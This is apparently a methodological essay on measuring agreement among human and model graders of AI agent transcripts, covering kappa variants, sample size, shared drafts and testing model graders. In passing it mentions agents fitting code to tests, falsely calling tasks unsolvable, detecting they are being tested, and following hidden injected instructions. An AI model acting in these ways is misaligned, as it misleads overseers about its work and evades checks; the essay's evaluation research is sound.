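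| Measure | Chance term, Table 1 | Result, Table 1 | Chance term, Table 2 | Result, Table 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | none | 0.85 | none | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| PABAK | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.89 |

The measures also diverge like this in practice. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same model grader twice over 179 failed attempts to judge whether the agent had acted on outdated information. Raw agreement was 91.6%, kappa 0.17, PABAK 0.83 and AC1 0.91. The team says kappa misrepresents the grader's reliability here because both runs answered "yes" more than 90% of the time. That explains the low kappa, but the reported figures also imply that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement. With so few "no" answers, the comparison can hardly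 show whether the grader can distinguish attempts that relied on outdated information from those that didn't. Teams with similarly lopsided results should publish the counts for all four combinations of answers, so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

### Ordered grades, several graders and times

Some grades have more than two levels. In *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026), people scored the work of coding agents as 0, 1 or 2 on each of 11 dimensions. Ordinary kappa treats a 1 against a 2 as being as bad a disagreement as a 0 against a 2. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version that gives partial credit for scores that are close. On a three-point scale, graders might get full credit for matching scores, half credit for scores one point apart, and none for a 0 against a 2. The formula stays the same, except that average credit replaces agreement.

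The choice between unweighted and weighted kappa can change the result considerably. In *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, Landis and Koch (1977) analysed the judgments of two neurologists who sorted 149 Winnipeg patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for only 43% of the patients, and kappa is 0.21. But most of the disagreements were by a single class. If judgments one class apart get two-thirds credit and those two classes apart get one-third, weighted kappa is 0.38. Since the weights are a matter of judgment, a team should choose them before it sees the grades. It should also report how often each grader used each grade, because neither kappa would show that one neurologist called 56% of the patients certain cases and the other only 30%.

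Fleiss' kappa is for three or more graders. Each attempt's score is the share of grader pairs that agree, so an attempt that two graders pass and a third fails scores 1/3. The observed agreement is the average of these scores. The agreement expected by chance is the sum of the squares of each grade's share of all the grades given. Different people can grade different attempts, as long as every attempt gets the same number of grades, because the calculation uses only the number of graders who chose each grade.

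Krippendorff's alpha works when transcripts have different numbers of grades, as often happens in a large review. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The calculation uses every available pair of grades for the same transcript and excludes transcripts with only one grade. Alpha also works with ordered grades and numbers, given a suitable rule for how far apart two grades are. Rare outcomes lower it much as they lower kappa, and it doesn't correct for bias in which grades are missing. If graders skip the transcripts they find confusing, alpha will overstate how consistent they are.

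The usual measure for times, or for scores on a long scale, is the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in the measurements that comes from real differences between the attempts rather than from the people measuring them. Suppose two people time three attempts from screen recordings. One gets 20, 40 and 60 minutes. The other always starts the clock ten minutes earlier and gets 30, 50 and 70. An ordinary correlation would be 1, because the two sets of times differ only by a constant. The absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation counts that constant gap as error. The variance is 400 between attempts and 50 between timers, so the result is 400 / 450, or 0.89.

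If the tasks had instead taken 38, 40 and 42 minutes by the first person's clock, with the same ten-minute gap, the variance between tasks would be only 4. The intraclass correlation would fall to 4 / 54, or 0.07, although the timers disagree by as much as before. Landis and Koch describe kappa as directly analogous to the intraclass correlation, and Table 2 shows much the same problem. When the attempts hardly differ, even small errors outweigh the differences between them. For times, a team should therefore also report the typical gap between timers in minutes.

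### What counts as high agreement?

Many researchers describe their kappa using the labels from Landis and Koch's paper. A kappa below 0 is "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". On this scale, agreement is substantial in Table 1 and fair in Table 2.

Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing their multiple sclerosis data. They gave no evidence that a kappa of 0.61 is good enough for any particular purpose. The labels also don't account for how common each grade is. The two graders who are right 95% of the time would have "almost perfect" agreement if half of the attempts succeeded, but "fair" agreement if 2% did.

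The labels become a bigger problem when researchers apply them to measures other than kappa. Agreement in Table 2 is fair by kappa, substantial by PABAK and almost perfect by AC1, so an author can get a better label by choosing a different measure. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* applied the labels to both measures in a study of personality disorder diagnoses. For one pair of raters, agreement on the same diagnoses was "moderate" by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" by AC1 (0.757). Vach and Gerke say that researchers should not use the scale for AC1, which tends to give much larger values than kappa.

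How much agreement is enough depends on how the team will use the grades. If two agents' pass rates differ by 40 percentage points, fairly inconsistent grading will probably still rank them in the same order, but it might change the order if they differ by only two points.

### Small samples and repeated attempts

Grading every attempt twice doubles the work, so teams often double-grade only a sample, and the resulting kappa can be very uncertain. Hsu gives a simple formula for its standard error, the square root of *p*ₒ(1 − *p*ₒ) / [*n*(1 − *p*ₑ)²], where *n* is the number of double-graded attempts. For Table 1, the standard error is 0.07, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.56 to 0.84. On Landis and Koch's scale, that interval runs from moderate to almost perfect agreement.

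The estimate of kappa from Table 2 is less precise, with a standard error of 0.23 and a range from about −0.22 to 0.68. The formula is only approximate with so few passes, but changing the grades on a single transcript also moves kappa substantially. Kappa would have been 0.32 if the graders had agreed on one more pass and one fewer fail, and 0.11 if they had agreed on one fewer pass and one more fail. Narrowing the range to ±0.1 would take roughly 200 double-graded transcripts at the rates in Table 1 and 2,000 at those in Table 2.

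In a simulation study, *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, Cicchetti and Fleiss found that weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the number of points on the scale. Meeting that minimum makes the statistical method valid, but the estimate may still be too imprecise to use.

A team could get more passes into its sample by picking attempts that passed the automatic tests, but kappa would then describe the sample rather than the full set of transcripts. In the 95% model, a team that balanced its sample evenly between real successes and failures would report a kappa of 0.81 for graders whose kappa on the full set is 0.25. Thompson and Walter recommend measuring reliability in a population where the outcome is about as common as it will be in use. A team that does take extra passes should weight the counts back to their true proportions before calculating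 kappa.

These standard errors also assume that transcripts are independent. But when an agent makes ten attempts at each task, as in UK AISI's study, an unclear rubric for one task may cause two graders to disagree on all ten attempts. *The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005) lists non-independent ratings, along with prevalence and bias, among the factors that can influence kappa.

By a standard approximation, *n* transcripts give about as much precision as *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] independent ones, where *m* is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between disagreements on the same task. If Table 1 came from ten attempts at each of ten tasks and ρ were 0.3, the 100 transcripts would be equivalent to about 27 independent ones, and the range around 0.70 would widen from ±0.14 to about ±0.27. A team can allow for this without guessing ρ by using a bootstrap, which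 recalculates kappa many times on random draws of whole tasks. Double-grading two attempts at each of 50 tasks is also better than double-grading ten attempts at each of ten tasks.

### Agreement before discussion, and accuracy

A team has to calculate agreement from the grades its graders gave before they discussed them. If A and B settled all 15 disputed attempts in Table 1 by discussion, kappa calculated from the settled grades would be 1 instead of 0.70. In *Trace2Eval*, two people scored each piece of work independently, and a third read both sets of scores and reasons before deciding the final score. Only the first two sets can show how consistent the scoring was, because counting the third person as another independent grader would inflate the measured agreement.

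The original agreement is also more informative about most of the data. If a team double-grades 100 transcripts and has one person grade each of the other 900, nobody adjudicates the 900, so those grades are as reliable as a single grader's.

Even properly measured agreement doesn't show that the grades are right, since people can be consistently wrong, as the invoice tests were. If two graders wrongly passed the same 20 attempts out of 100 and graded the rest correctly, their kappa would be 1, but each would be 80% accurate.

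Agreement puts an upper limit on accuracy. When two graders disagree about a pass or a fail, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average accuracy can't be higher than (1 + *p*ₒ) / 2. For Table 1 this is 92.5%. The lower limit is (1 − *p*ₒ) / 2, or 7.5%, so high agreement alone doesn't show that the graders are accurate. Agreement is much stronger evidence of accuracy in Gwet's model, but only because the graders' errors are independent in it. Thompson and Walter warn that real errors may not be. Two people with the same training may well overlook the same fault, and two runs of one model are even more likely to.

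Fan and colleagues accept that agreement between model graders cannot establish that their categories are real. They asked two people to label 12 of the failures, half of which the model graders had disagreed on. On five of the 12, both people chose the same label, which differed from the model's. In some of these, the agent had named a person when the question called for a date. The model grader labeled this as outdated information, while both people labeled it as an answer in the wrong form. The people could be wrong too, since they also saw only the transcript and the rubric. To find an error that all the graders share, a team needs evidence from outside the transcript, such as the result of running the invoice program on a new file.

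## How often do human graders agree about agent transcripts?

In studies from 2025 and 2026, people who graded the same attempt usually agreed about whether the agent had succeeded. Their agreement about why or at which step an attempt failed ranged from nearly perfect to no better than chance. This variation comes partly from the labels and partly from differences in the tasks, the graders and how each team calculated agreement.

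### Did the agent succeed?

A computer-use agent operates ordinary desktop programs by reading screenshots, clicking, typing and running commands. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents notice and repair their own mistakes. Ten graduate students in AI graded the attempts. They read the instruction, the grading rules, the full list of actions and the screenshots. They then marked each rubric item as a pass or fail and cited the steps that supported each mark. An attempt succeeded only if it passed every item. For three of the agents, a second student independently graded 30% of the attempts.

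The students agreed on 97.7% of attempts by the agent Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (kappa 0.88), 89.2% of those by EvoCUA-32B (0.77) and 98.6% of those by OpenCUA-72B (0.86). Their raw agreement was highest for OpenCUA but their kappa was not, probably because OpenCUA was the weakest of the three agents and rarely succeeded.

Hu and colleagues don't report how many attempts the 30% samples contained, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for these agreement rates. The rates for Qwen and EvoCUA also match, to the last published digit, those from a separate comparison between people and a model grader on 43 and 37 tasks. This could be a coincidence, or one table could contain figures from the other by mistake.

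*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), a larger study, found similar agreement. Nine graduate students judged 931 attempts by agents that operate phones, with two to four students judging each attempt. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time. About half of the attempts succeeded, so pairs would agree about 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be roughly 0.77.

Agreement was lower when graders had to decide what a user would accept. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) hired outside annotators to judge whether a reasonable user would consider an agent's web tasks done. The annotators first practiced on ten attempts with known answers. On 103 attempts with two graders each, the graders agreed 79.6% of the time, and kappa was 0.57. If a user asks for a restaurant booking through one website and the agent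 makes it through another, for example, two careful graders can both see what happened and still disagree about whether the task was done.

Different teams may also use different standards, so high agreement within one team doesn't guarantee that another would give the same grades. The expert annotators for AgentRewardBench, another collection of web transcripts, agreed with one another 89.3% of the time. Using their own rules, Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that these annotators had passed and judged eight of them to be failures.

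### Judging the finished work

Graders can also ignore the transcript and look only at what the agent produced. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents 240 freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, video production and data analysis. Three evaluators compared each result with the original professional's work and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. This took 11.4 minutes on average, and the majority decision counted. Agreement between the evaluators was 94.4%.

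That is higher than in most of the transcript studies, but chance agreement is also high here because the six agents succeeded on only 0.8% to 2.5% of the projects. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% would agree about 95% of the time. Individual evaluators must have accepted somewhat more than that, because a success required more than one vote in favour. If 94.4% is the average agreement between pairs, the evaluators were split on about 8% of the projects. Combined with the published success rates, that implies a kappa of only about 0.15 to 0.35. Many of the rejections were also easy to judge, such as when agents delivered a video of about eight seconds to a client who had asked for eight minutes.

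The evaluators agreed much less when they compared two AI products and either chose the one closer to what the client wanted or called a tie. They agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. Most disagreements involved a tie, and the probability that two evaluators chose opposite products was only 5.9%. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less about acceptance as AI work becomes more complex, so the 94.4% figure may not apply to agents that produce plausible work more often.

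### Why did it fail?

Some labels describing an agent's process need little more interpretation than a pass or fail. In *Hippo* (2026), two annotators read 200 attempts that an automatic evaluator had accepted, and judged whether each success was genuine or lucky. They agreed on 195 (kappa 0.95). These figures imply that the sample contained similar numbers of genuine and lucky successes, so kappa might be lower in an ordinary set of passes if lucky ones are rare.

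Choosing among several causes of failure is harder. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed attempts by coding agents that work in a terminal. The attempts came from seven models, each with three scaffolds. Two of the four annotators labelled each attempt, identifying the decisive error, the one that determined the eventual failure, and choosing its cause from nine types. The most common cause was a false premise. For example, one agent saw a message that the program "sudo" was missing and wrongly concluded that it lacked permission to do the task.

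Kappa for the cause was 0.83, and it ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the study's main labels. This is the largest of the studies, but both annotators started from the same draft written by a language model, which could have raised their agreement.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) labels a different kind of failure, unsafe actions by agents. About half of its 1,000 artificial transcripts contain one. In one transcript, hidden instructions lead an agent to skip a check and post an unverified summary to a chat channel. Each unsafe transcript has labels for the risk source (what introduced the danger), the failure mode (what the agent did wrong) and the real-world harm.

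Three graduate students in computer science independently labelled 50 unsafe transcripts. Their labels matched the final ones 84.7% of the time for both risk source and harm, and 67.3% of the time for failure mode. Individual students' agreement with the final failure mode labels ranged from 60% to 72%.

These percentages measure how often the students agreed with labels that other reviewers had already audited. The students may have agreed with one another more or less often. If they made errors independently and rarely chose the same wrong category, two students would have agreed on about 72% of the risk sources (0.847²) and 45% of the failure modes. If they tended to choose the same alternative label, they would have agreed more often, and the audited label might have been wrong.

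### When did it go wrong?

Zhao and colleagues also asked when each attempt failed. Annotators marked three points: the step with the decisive error, the step after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. In one attempt, a command to enter a project folder silently failed at step 2. By step 6 the agent had committed to building a website in the wrong folder, and no error message appeared until step 23.

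Weighted kappa was at least 0.94 for all three time points, higher than the 0.83 for cause. But weighted kappa gives credit for near misses, and step numbers cover a wide range. Suppose one annotator places the error at steps 3, 10, 25 and 60 of four attempts, and another places it two steps later each time. They never choose the same step, so ordinary kappa is 0. Weighted kappa is 0.92 if the penalty grows in proportion to the distance, and over 0.99 if it grows with the square of the distance. A high value means the annotators found the same part of the transcript, but they may still have disagreed about the exact step.

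Modgil (2026) found almost the opposite in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*. Three annotators read one transcript of 56 actions, in which an agent struggled with a software bug and eventually fixed it. They marked each action at which they thought someone should have told the agent to pause, reflect or clarify what it was unsure about. They worked independently with the same written rubric, and flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions.

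When Modgil ignored the type of intervention and compared only which actions the three annotators had flagged, kappa was 0.35 for one pair of annotators, 0.09 for another and −0.18 for the last. Krippendorff's alpha for all three was 0.05. The pair with the highest kappa had three flagged actions in common, when about one would be expected by chance. The pair with the lowest kappa had none in common, and no action was flagged by all three annotators.

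These figures are very uncertain because they come from so few flags on a single transcript. One more action flagged by both annotators would have raised the highest kappa from 0.35 to 0.51, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.19. The calculation also counted flags on neighbouring actions as disagreement. It is reasonable to conclude that these annotators disagreed about when to intervene, but the study cannot show how much people disagree in general.

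Graders who agree on the step where an agent failed may still be wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had a person with a software-engineering background mark where agents failed in 40 attempts, ten of which were successes included as decoys. It then compared the labels with the agent's probability of success at each step. The person avoided flagging successful attempts, but placed most labels where the probability had already fallen or did not change. A second person might well have chosen the same steps, since a visible symptom is easier to find than the action that caused it.

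### The problem with a shared draft

Zhao and colleagues considered fully manual labelling too expensive for their full set of 1,794 transcripts, which included successful attempts and had more than 63,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore drafted labels for each transcript, with supporting evidence. Because even strong models often misjudge the results of code, two annotators then independently read the complete transcript, checked the evidence and decided every final label.

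This is a sensible way to get labels, but it makes agreement harder to measure. If both annotators leave a plausible draft label unchanged, they agree without having reached that label independently. Suppose they both keep the draft label in 70% of attempts and agree on 60% of the others. Raw agreement would be 88%, although they would agree much less often without the draft. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the annotators changed a label, so the size of the effect is unknown.

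In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed a language model's annotations of 25 transcripts. On average, they agreed with the model 95.7% of the time and with one another 92.6%. If each expert had rejected a random 4.3% of the annotations, two experts would still have agreed about 92% of the time. Their agreement with one another is therefore weak evidence that they recognised the same errors.

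Rosset and colleagues came closer to a direct test. Their annotators first graded each attempt alone, then saw a model grader's verdict and reasoning and could revise their answer. They changed 16.6% of their judgments about success, and kappa between the annotators and the model rose from 0.39 to 0.63. But the annotators hardly became more consistent with one another. Raw agreement between them rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, while kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53.

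This suggests that seeing the same model output doesn't always inflate agreement between people. However, these annotators had already committed to an answer when they saw the output. Annotators in the coding-agent study saw the draft before they had formed an opinion, so it had more chance to influence them.

The audit of *ATBench* also suggests that reviewers who check existing labels keep some they would not have chosen themselves. Reviewers changed 67 of the existing failure-mode labels, or about 13%. When the three students chose failure modes themselves, a third of their choices differed from the final label. This difference could also arise simply because the students made more mistakes.

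The 0.83 for cause is best read as agreement between people who checked the same draft, so it is probably higher than independent annotators would achieve. The size of the difference is unknown, but the team could estimate it by having two people label about a hundred randomly chosen transcripts without drafts.

### Does agreement fall from outcome to cause to timing?

| Label | Study | Attempts | Agreement |
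|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Hu and colleagues | 30% of attempts by three agents | kappa 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Outcome | Rosset and colleagues | 103 | kappa 0.57 |
| Outcome, from finished work | Mazeika and colleagues | 240 projects | 94.4% |
| Cause | Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 | kappa 0.83, with a shared draft |
| Cause and type of failure | Li and colleagues | 50 | 84.7% and 67.3%, against audited labels |
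| Timing of the error | Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 | weighted kappa at least 0.94, with a shared draft |
| Timing of an intervention | Modgil | 1 | kappa −0.18 to 0.35 |

These studies do not establish that agreement falls as labels need more interpretation. The pattern appears if the computer-use study is placed first, *ATBench* second and the intervention study last, but they used different tasks, graders and measures. The coding-agent study also contradicts the pattern, since it found higher agreement for timing than for cause.

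Comparisons within a study are more informative because the graders and attempts stay the same. Rosset and colleagues asked the same annotators whether the task was done and whether the agent had carried it out well. The answers can differ because a website may block an agent that did everything right. Kappa was 0.57 for the outcome and 0.45 for the process, or 0.36 when the researchers derived the process grade from the annotators' detailed scores. This fits the pattern, but each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.09, so the gap between 0.57 and 0.45 could be due to chance. The process grade also measures how well the agent worked, not why it failed.

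The *ATBench* audit found a similar pattern. Reviewers changed the safe or unsafe verdict on only 5 of 1,000 transcripts, but corrected at least one of the detailed labels on 129 of the roughly 500 unsafe ones. However, the researchers had designed each transcript to be clearly safe or unsafe, which made the verdicts easier to agree on. Hu and colleagues' students also marked the type of error and the step where it began, which could have provided a better test, but the paper reports agreement only on success.

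There is thus modest evidence that people agree more about outcomes than about causes. It is unclear where timing ranks, because the two studies gave annotators different tasks. The coding-agent annotators knew that the attempt had failed and looked back for an error that fitted a definition. The annotators in the intervention study had to decide when an agent's difficulties justified interrupting it, which depends partly on the annotator's patience. The methods widened the gap in agreement further, since the coding-agent study gave credit for near misses and supplied a draft, while the intervention study did neither.

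### What made agreement higher or lower

Clear definitions seem to improve agreement most. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), two annotators labelled 185 attempts by agents that operate graphical interfaces, using seven labels that could apply in any combination. Kappa was 0.79 for "loop" and 0.47 for "other". Annotators can identify a loop from repeated actions in the transcript, but to use "other" they must each decide where the remaining categories end.

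In the intervention study, one annotator misunderstood the task at first and marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification, apparently labelling the type of each step instead of flagging problems. Modgil discarded those labels and gave the annotator clearer instructions, which stressed that interventions should be rare. This fixed the misunderstanding, but the annotators still had different ideas about when an agent needs help. In the final labels, one of the three flagged 13 actions for clarification, while the other two flagged two each.

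More categories give graders more ways to disagree, but overlap between categories also matters. *ATBench* has 8 risk sources, 10 harms and 14 failure modes. Students matched the final label equally often for risk sources and harms, so the number of categories cannot fully explain disagreement. Some failure modes are hard to separate. For example, choosing a malicious tool counts as "improper tool use" and interacting with a malicious component counts as "insecure interaction or execution", but one action can fit both. Annotators had to use their judgment to pick the label most central to the chain of events.

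Letting graders apply several labels at once avoids that choice but makes complete agreement harder. In *LocalLSTC*, the annotators agreed 87.6% of the time about whether any label applied (kappa 0.75), but chose exactly the same set of labels for only 63.2% of attempts. Graders who agreed 94% of the time on each of seven unrelated labels would choose identical sets only about 65% of the time, so a team that reports agreement on full sets will seem less consistent than one that reports agreement on each label separately.

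Requiring evidence probably also helps, since graders sometimes disagree only because one of them has missed something. In the study by Rosset and colleagues, when annotators changed their grades after seeing the model's reasoning, they nearly always changed success to failure, after the reasoning showed them a fault they had overlooked. Asking graders to cite steps, as Hu and colleagues did, forces them to look for evidence and makes disputes easier to settle. None of these studies compared the same graders with and without that requirement, so its effect on agreement is uncertain.

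The effect of expertise is even less clear. The graduate students in the computer-use study agreed with each other more than the outside annotators who graded web tasks did, but the two groups followed different rules and graded different attempts. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that more experienced evaluators and more time could offset the fall in agreement they expect as AI work becomes more complex. Testing the effect of expertise would require experts and non-experts to grade the same attempts under the same rubric.

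## When can a model do the grading?

Reading the 6,390 transcripts from AISI's security tests would take one person about 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work, even at half an hour each, and many of them need an expert. Even ordinary chatbot conversations can be hard to grade. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, reviewed conversations that involved complex code, several languages or detailed knowledge of pop culture, and found that reviewing one thoroughly could require extensive research.

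A model grader is much faster, but whether its grades are good enough depends on the question.

### Building a model grader

In their joint guide, Dubois and colleagues use the word "scanner" for any automated method of finding a pattern in transcripts. A scanner can be a program that searches for certain words or a model grader that answers a question about each transcript. Their worked example is a scanner that finds refusals in security tasks.

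They first prepared the logs by removing empty and incomplete runs, putting the scores and other details into a common format, and checking that every model had the same number of attempts at each evaluation. Removing incomplete runs can introduce bias if, for example, runs on the hardest tasks crash most often. Evaluators may also need to remove personal data or add information that the transcript lacks. For example, a grader looking for cheating may need the intended solution, because without it a forbidden shortcut can look like a clever answer.

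The team then read some transcripts and tried a keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, because models worded their refusals differently, especially across generations. So the team moved on to a model grader.

The question given to a model grader needs definitions as careful as those in a rubric for people. Dubois and colleagues recommend putting everything that affects the grade into the rubric and using the rest of the prompt only to explain the procedure. People and the model can then work from the same definitions. Explaining how similar categories differ also helps. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a model grader built to find cases in which a model's written reasoning did not match its final answer. The researchers told the grader to distinguish ideas the model was only exploring from conclusions it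 had reached, since otherwise every abandoned idea could look like a contradiction.

Evaluators must also decide how much of the transcript to show the grader. Models can overlook details in the middle of a long text, so it often helps to split a transcript into pieces or include only certain messages. But some labels require the whole transcript. An agent may refuse at first and then do the task, and a grader that saw only the opening would count this as a complete refusal. Dubois and colleagues therefore gave their refusal grader entire transcripts.

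In early trials on a few transcripts, the grader sometimes carried on with the security task instead of grading the transcript. The team fixed this by clarifying the context in the prompt. Model graders can also refuse to analyse a transcript, or report something that isn't in it. To reduce false reports, the guide recommends asking for an explanation before the grade and requiring the grader to cite the relevant passage, for example by line number. If a grader reports that the invoice agent wrote code to fit the test, it should cite step 5, where a person can see the added line. Citations make false reports easy to catch, but they don't help find faults the grader missed.

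*Inspect Scout* is an open-source tool for building and running transcript scanners. Meridian Labs developed it with UK AISI, and CAISI suggested features based on its own work, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. The user writes a question, such as whether a fault in the environment prevented the agent from finishing, and chooses whether the answer should be yes or no, a number, or a category. Scout has a model answer the question for each transcript and collects the answers in a table, with explanations and links to the messages cited. It can also run keyword searches, resume an interrupted scan and compare the results with human labels. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes the ready-made scanners, which look for refusals, signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, and attempts to use unavailable tools.

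Users still need to check what the grader receives. One of Scout's functions for turning a transcript into text omits system messages by default. System messages are the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and they may include rules the grader needs to know.

### Testing it against human labels

To test a model grader, people label a sample of transcripts without seeing its answers. The sample should cover every category in the rubric and include transcripts in which the grader found nothing, so that people can find cases it missed.

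Three measures describe the errors on a yes-or-no label:

- Recall is the share of real cases that the grader flags.
- Specificity is the share of attempts without the behaviour that the grader correctly leaves unflagged.
- Precision is the share of flags that are real cases.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 1 for a perfect grader.

Dubois and colleagues tested the refusal grader on 400 transcripts. It achieved an F1 score of 0.998 on whether the agent had refused, and chose the correct one of four refusal categories 99.0% of the time. (The paper names the grader as GPT-5 in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which model was tested.) These results are excellent, but they are weak evidence of how well a model would grade something more subjective. The team considered refusals objective enough for a single researcher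 to label.

While reviewing the results, the team noticed that some agents had abandoned a task by claiming that it was unsolvable or that the environment was broken. They expanded the definition of an indirect refusal to include claims that a task was unsolvable, then reran the grader and compared it with the same validation set. The new definition is sensible, but the test was weak because the team had just used those transcripts to improve the rubric. Changing a definition can also make some of the old human labels wrong.

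A fairer method is to divide the labelled transcripts into two sets. Evaluators can revise the grader against the first set as often as they like, then use the second set once to estimate the grader's errors. If they revise the grader again because of what they find in the second set, they need newly labelled transcripts for another test.

Dubois and colleagues labelled 25% of their dataset, but they list the right sample size as an open question. The number of real cases in the sample matters more than the percentage of the dataset labelled. If a grader finds 27 of 30 labelled refusals, its recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 97%. If it finds 270 of 300, the interval narrows to 86% to 93%.

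### Why most flags for a rare event are false

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and cheats in 10 of them. A model grader with 90% recall finds nine of the 10. If its specificity is 95%, it also flags 5% of the 990 honest attempts, or about 50. Only nine of the 59 or so flags are correct, so precision is about 15%.

In general,

precision = π*r* / [π*r* + (1 − π)(1 − *s*)],

where π is the share of attempts with the behaviour, *r* is recall and *s* is specificity. The same grader becomes much more precise if cheating is common:

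| Attempts with cheating, out of 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |

Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. With 10 real cases, the grader classifies about 95% of the attempts correctly, but a grader that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly. A team that used the share of flagged attempts as the cheating rate would report 5.9% when the true rate is 1%.

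A validation set can also hide low precision. Evaluators have good reason to include extra examples of a rare behaviour, since otherwise they would have too few to measure recall. But if half of the set is real cases, they will measure a precision of 95%, then get 15% when they run the grader on all their transcripts. They should use such a set to measure recall and specificity, then calculate precision from the formula with a realistic value for the prevalence, π.

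The grader in this example is still useful for screening. People can read 59 transcripts instead of 1,000 and discard the false alarms, much as CAISI did in its search for cheating. Without that human check, the grader would need far higher specificity. At 99%, it would raise about 10 false flags alongside the nine true ones, and at 99.9%, about one. Specificity that high is hard to demonstrate. Even if a grader raised no false alarms on 400 honest attempts, evaluators could be 95% confident only that its false-alarm rate was below about 0.75%, which would allow about seven false flags among the 990 honest attempts.

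The missed case is harder to deal with. It is one of about 941 unflagged transcripts, and someone who read a random 100 of them would have an 11% chance of finding it. Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader scanner first. For instance, evaluators can flag all internet use and have people check those transcripts for agents that looked up the answer online. Evaluators can also write artificial examples of the behaviour, although a grader may find these easier to spot than real ones.

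### How closely do models match people?

In *Trace2Eval*, Shi and colleagues compared a model grader with two human graders on 56 pieces of work by coding agents. The model used evidence from the source code and from running the programs. It scored each piece three times, and the team rounded the average to 0, 1 or 2. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the two human graders, and the average of the model's kappas with each of them.

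| Dimension | Two people | Model and person |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements implemented | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Code runs | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Data are authentic | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Readability | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Robustness | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Use of time and memory | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| Repair cost | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Architecture | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Interface and interaction | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Presentation of information | 0.37 | 0.29 |
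| Extra features | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The model's grades agreed with people's grades less than people's grades agreed with each other on all 11 dimensions. The gap was small for architecture and the authenticity of data, but large for whether the code ran and how well the interface worked. For readability and robustness, people's grades hardly agreed with each other beyond chance, so they are a poor standard for judging the model.

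Shi and colleagues nevertheless argue that the model can partly replace human graders. Their best evidence is that it agreed with the final human scores 93.0% of the time on whether work deserved more than a 0, compared with 92.9% for the two people. Interpreting this requires knowing how common zeros were. If 93% of the work deserved at least a 1, a grader that never gave a 0 would do equally well. The model was also within one point of the final score 97.5% of the time, but on this scale a grader that gave everything a 1 would always be that close.

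The comparison with the final scores favours the human graders, because the third annotator who set those scores had read their grades and reasons. But the team had also revised the model's instructions over several rounds to match the final scores for these same pieces of work, so the model might do worse on new ones.

Fan and colleagues used a model grader for a more specific question, whether an agent had failed because it acted on outdated information. Two people also labelled 12 of the failures. They agreed with the model's yes-or-no answers 58% and 42% of the time, and with each other 83% of the time. With so few cases, these figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 58% (seven out of 12) runs from about 32% to 81%. Half of the 12 were disputed cases, so the model would probably agree with people more often on typical failures.

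The model attributed failures to outdated information more often than either person did. It gave that cause for six of the 12 failures, while one person gave it for three and the other for one. Fan and colleagues therefore treat the model's rates as upper limits. For their main result, they counted a failure only if graders from two different model families both attributed it to outdated information. One grader did so for 64% of 36 failures and the other for 56%, but both did so for only 44%.

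Model graders compared better with people in a study of agents' moment-to-moment behavior. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of labels with three levels of detail: 10 broad actions such as "planning", 46 sub-actions and 120 fine categories. People and models used them to label short quotes from transcripts.

| Level of detail | Two people (90 quotes) | Person and model (36 quotes) | Models with one another (10 transcripts) |
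|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 0.81 | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| 46 sub-actions | 0.44 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| 120 fine categories | 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.66 to 0.71 |

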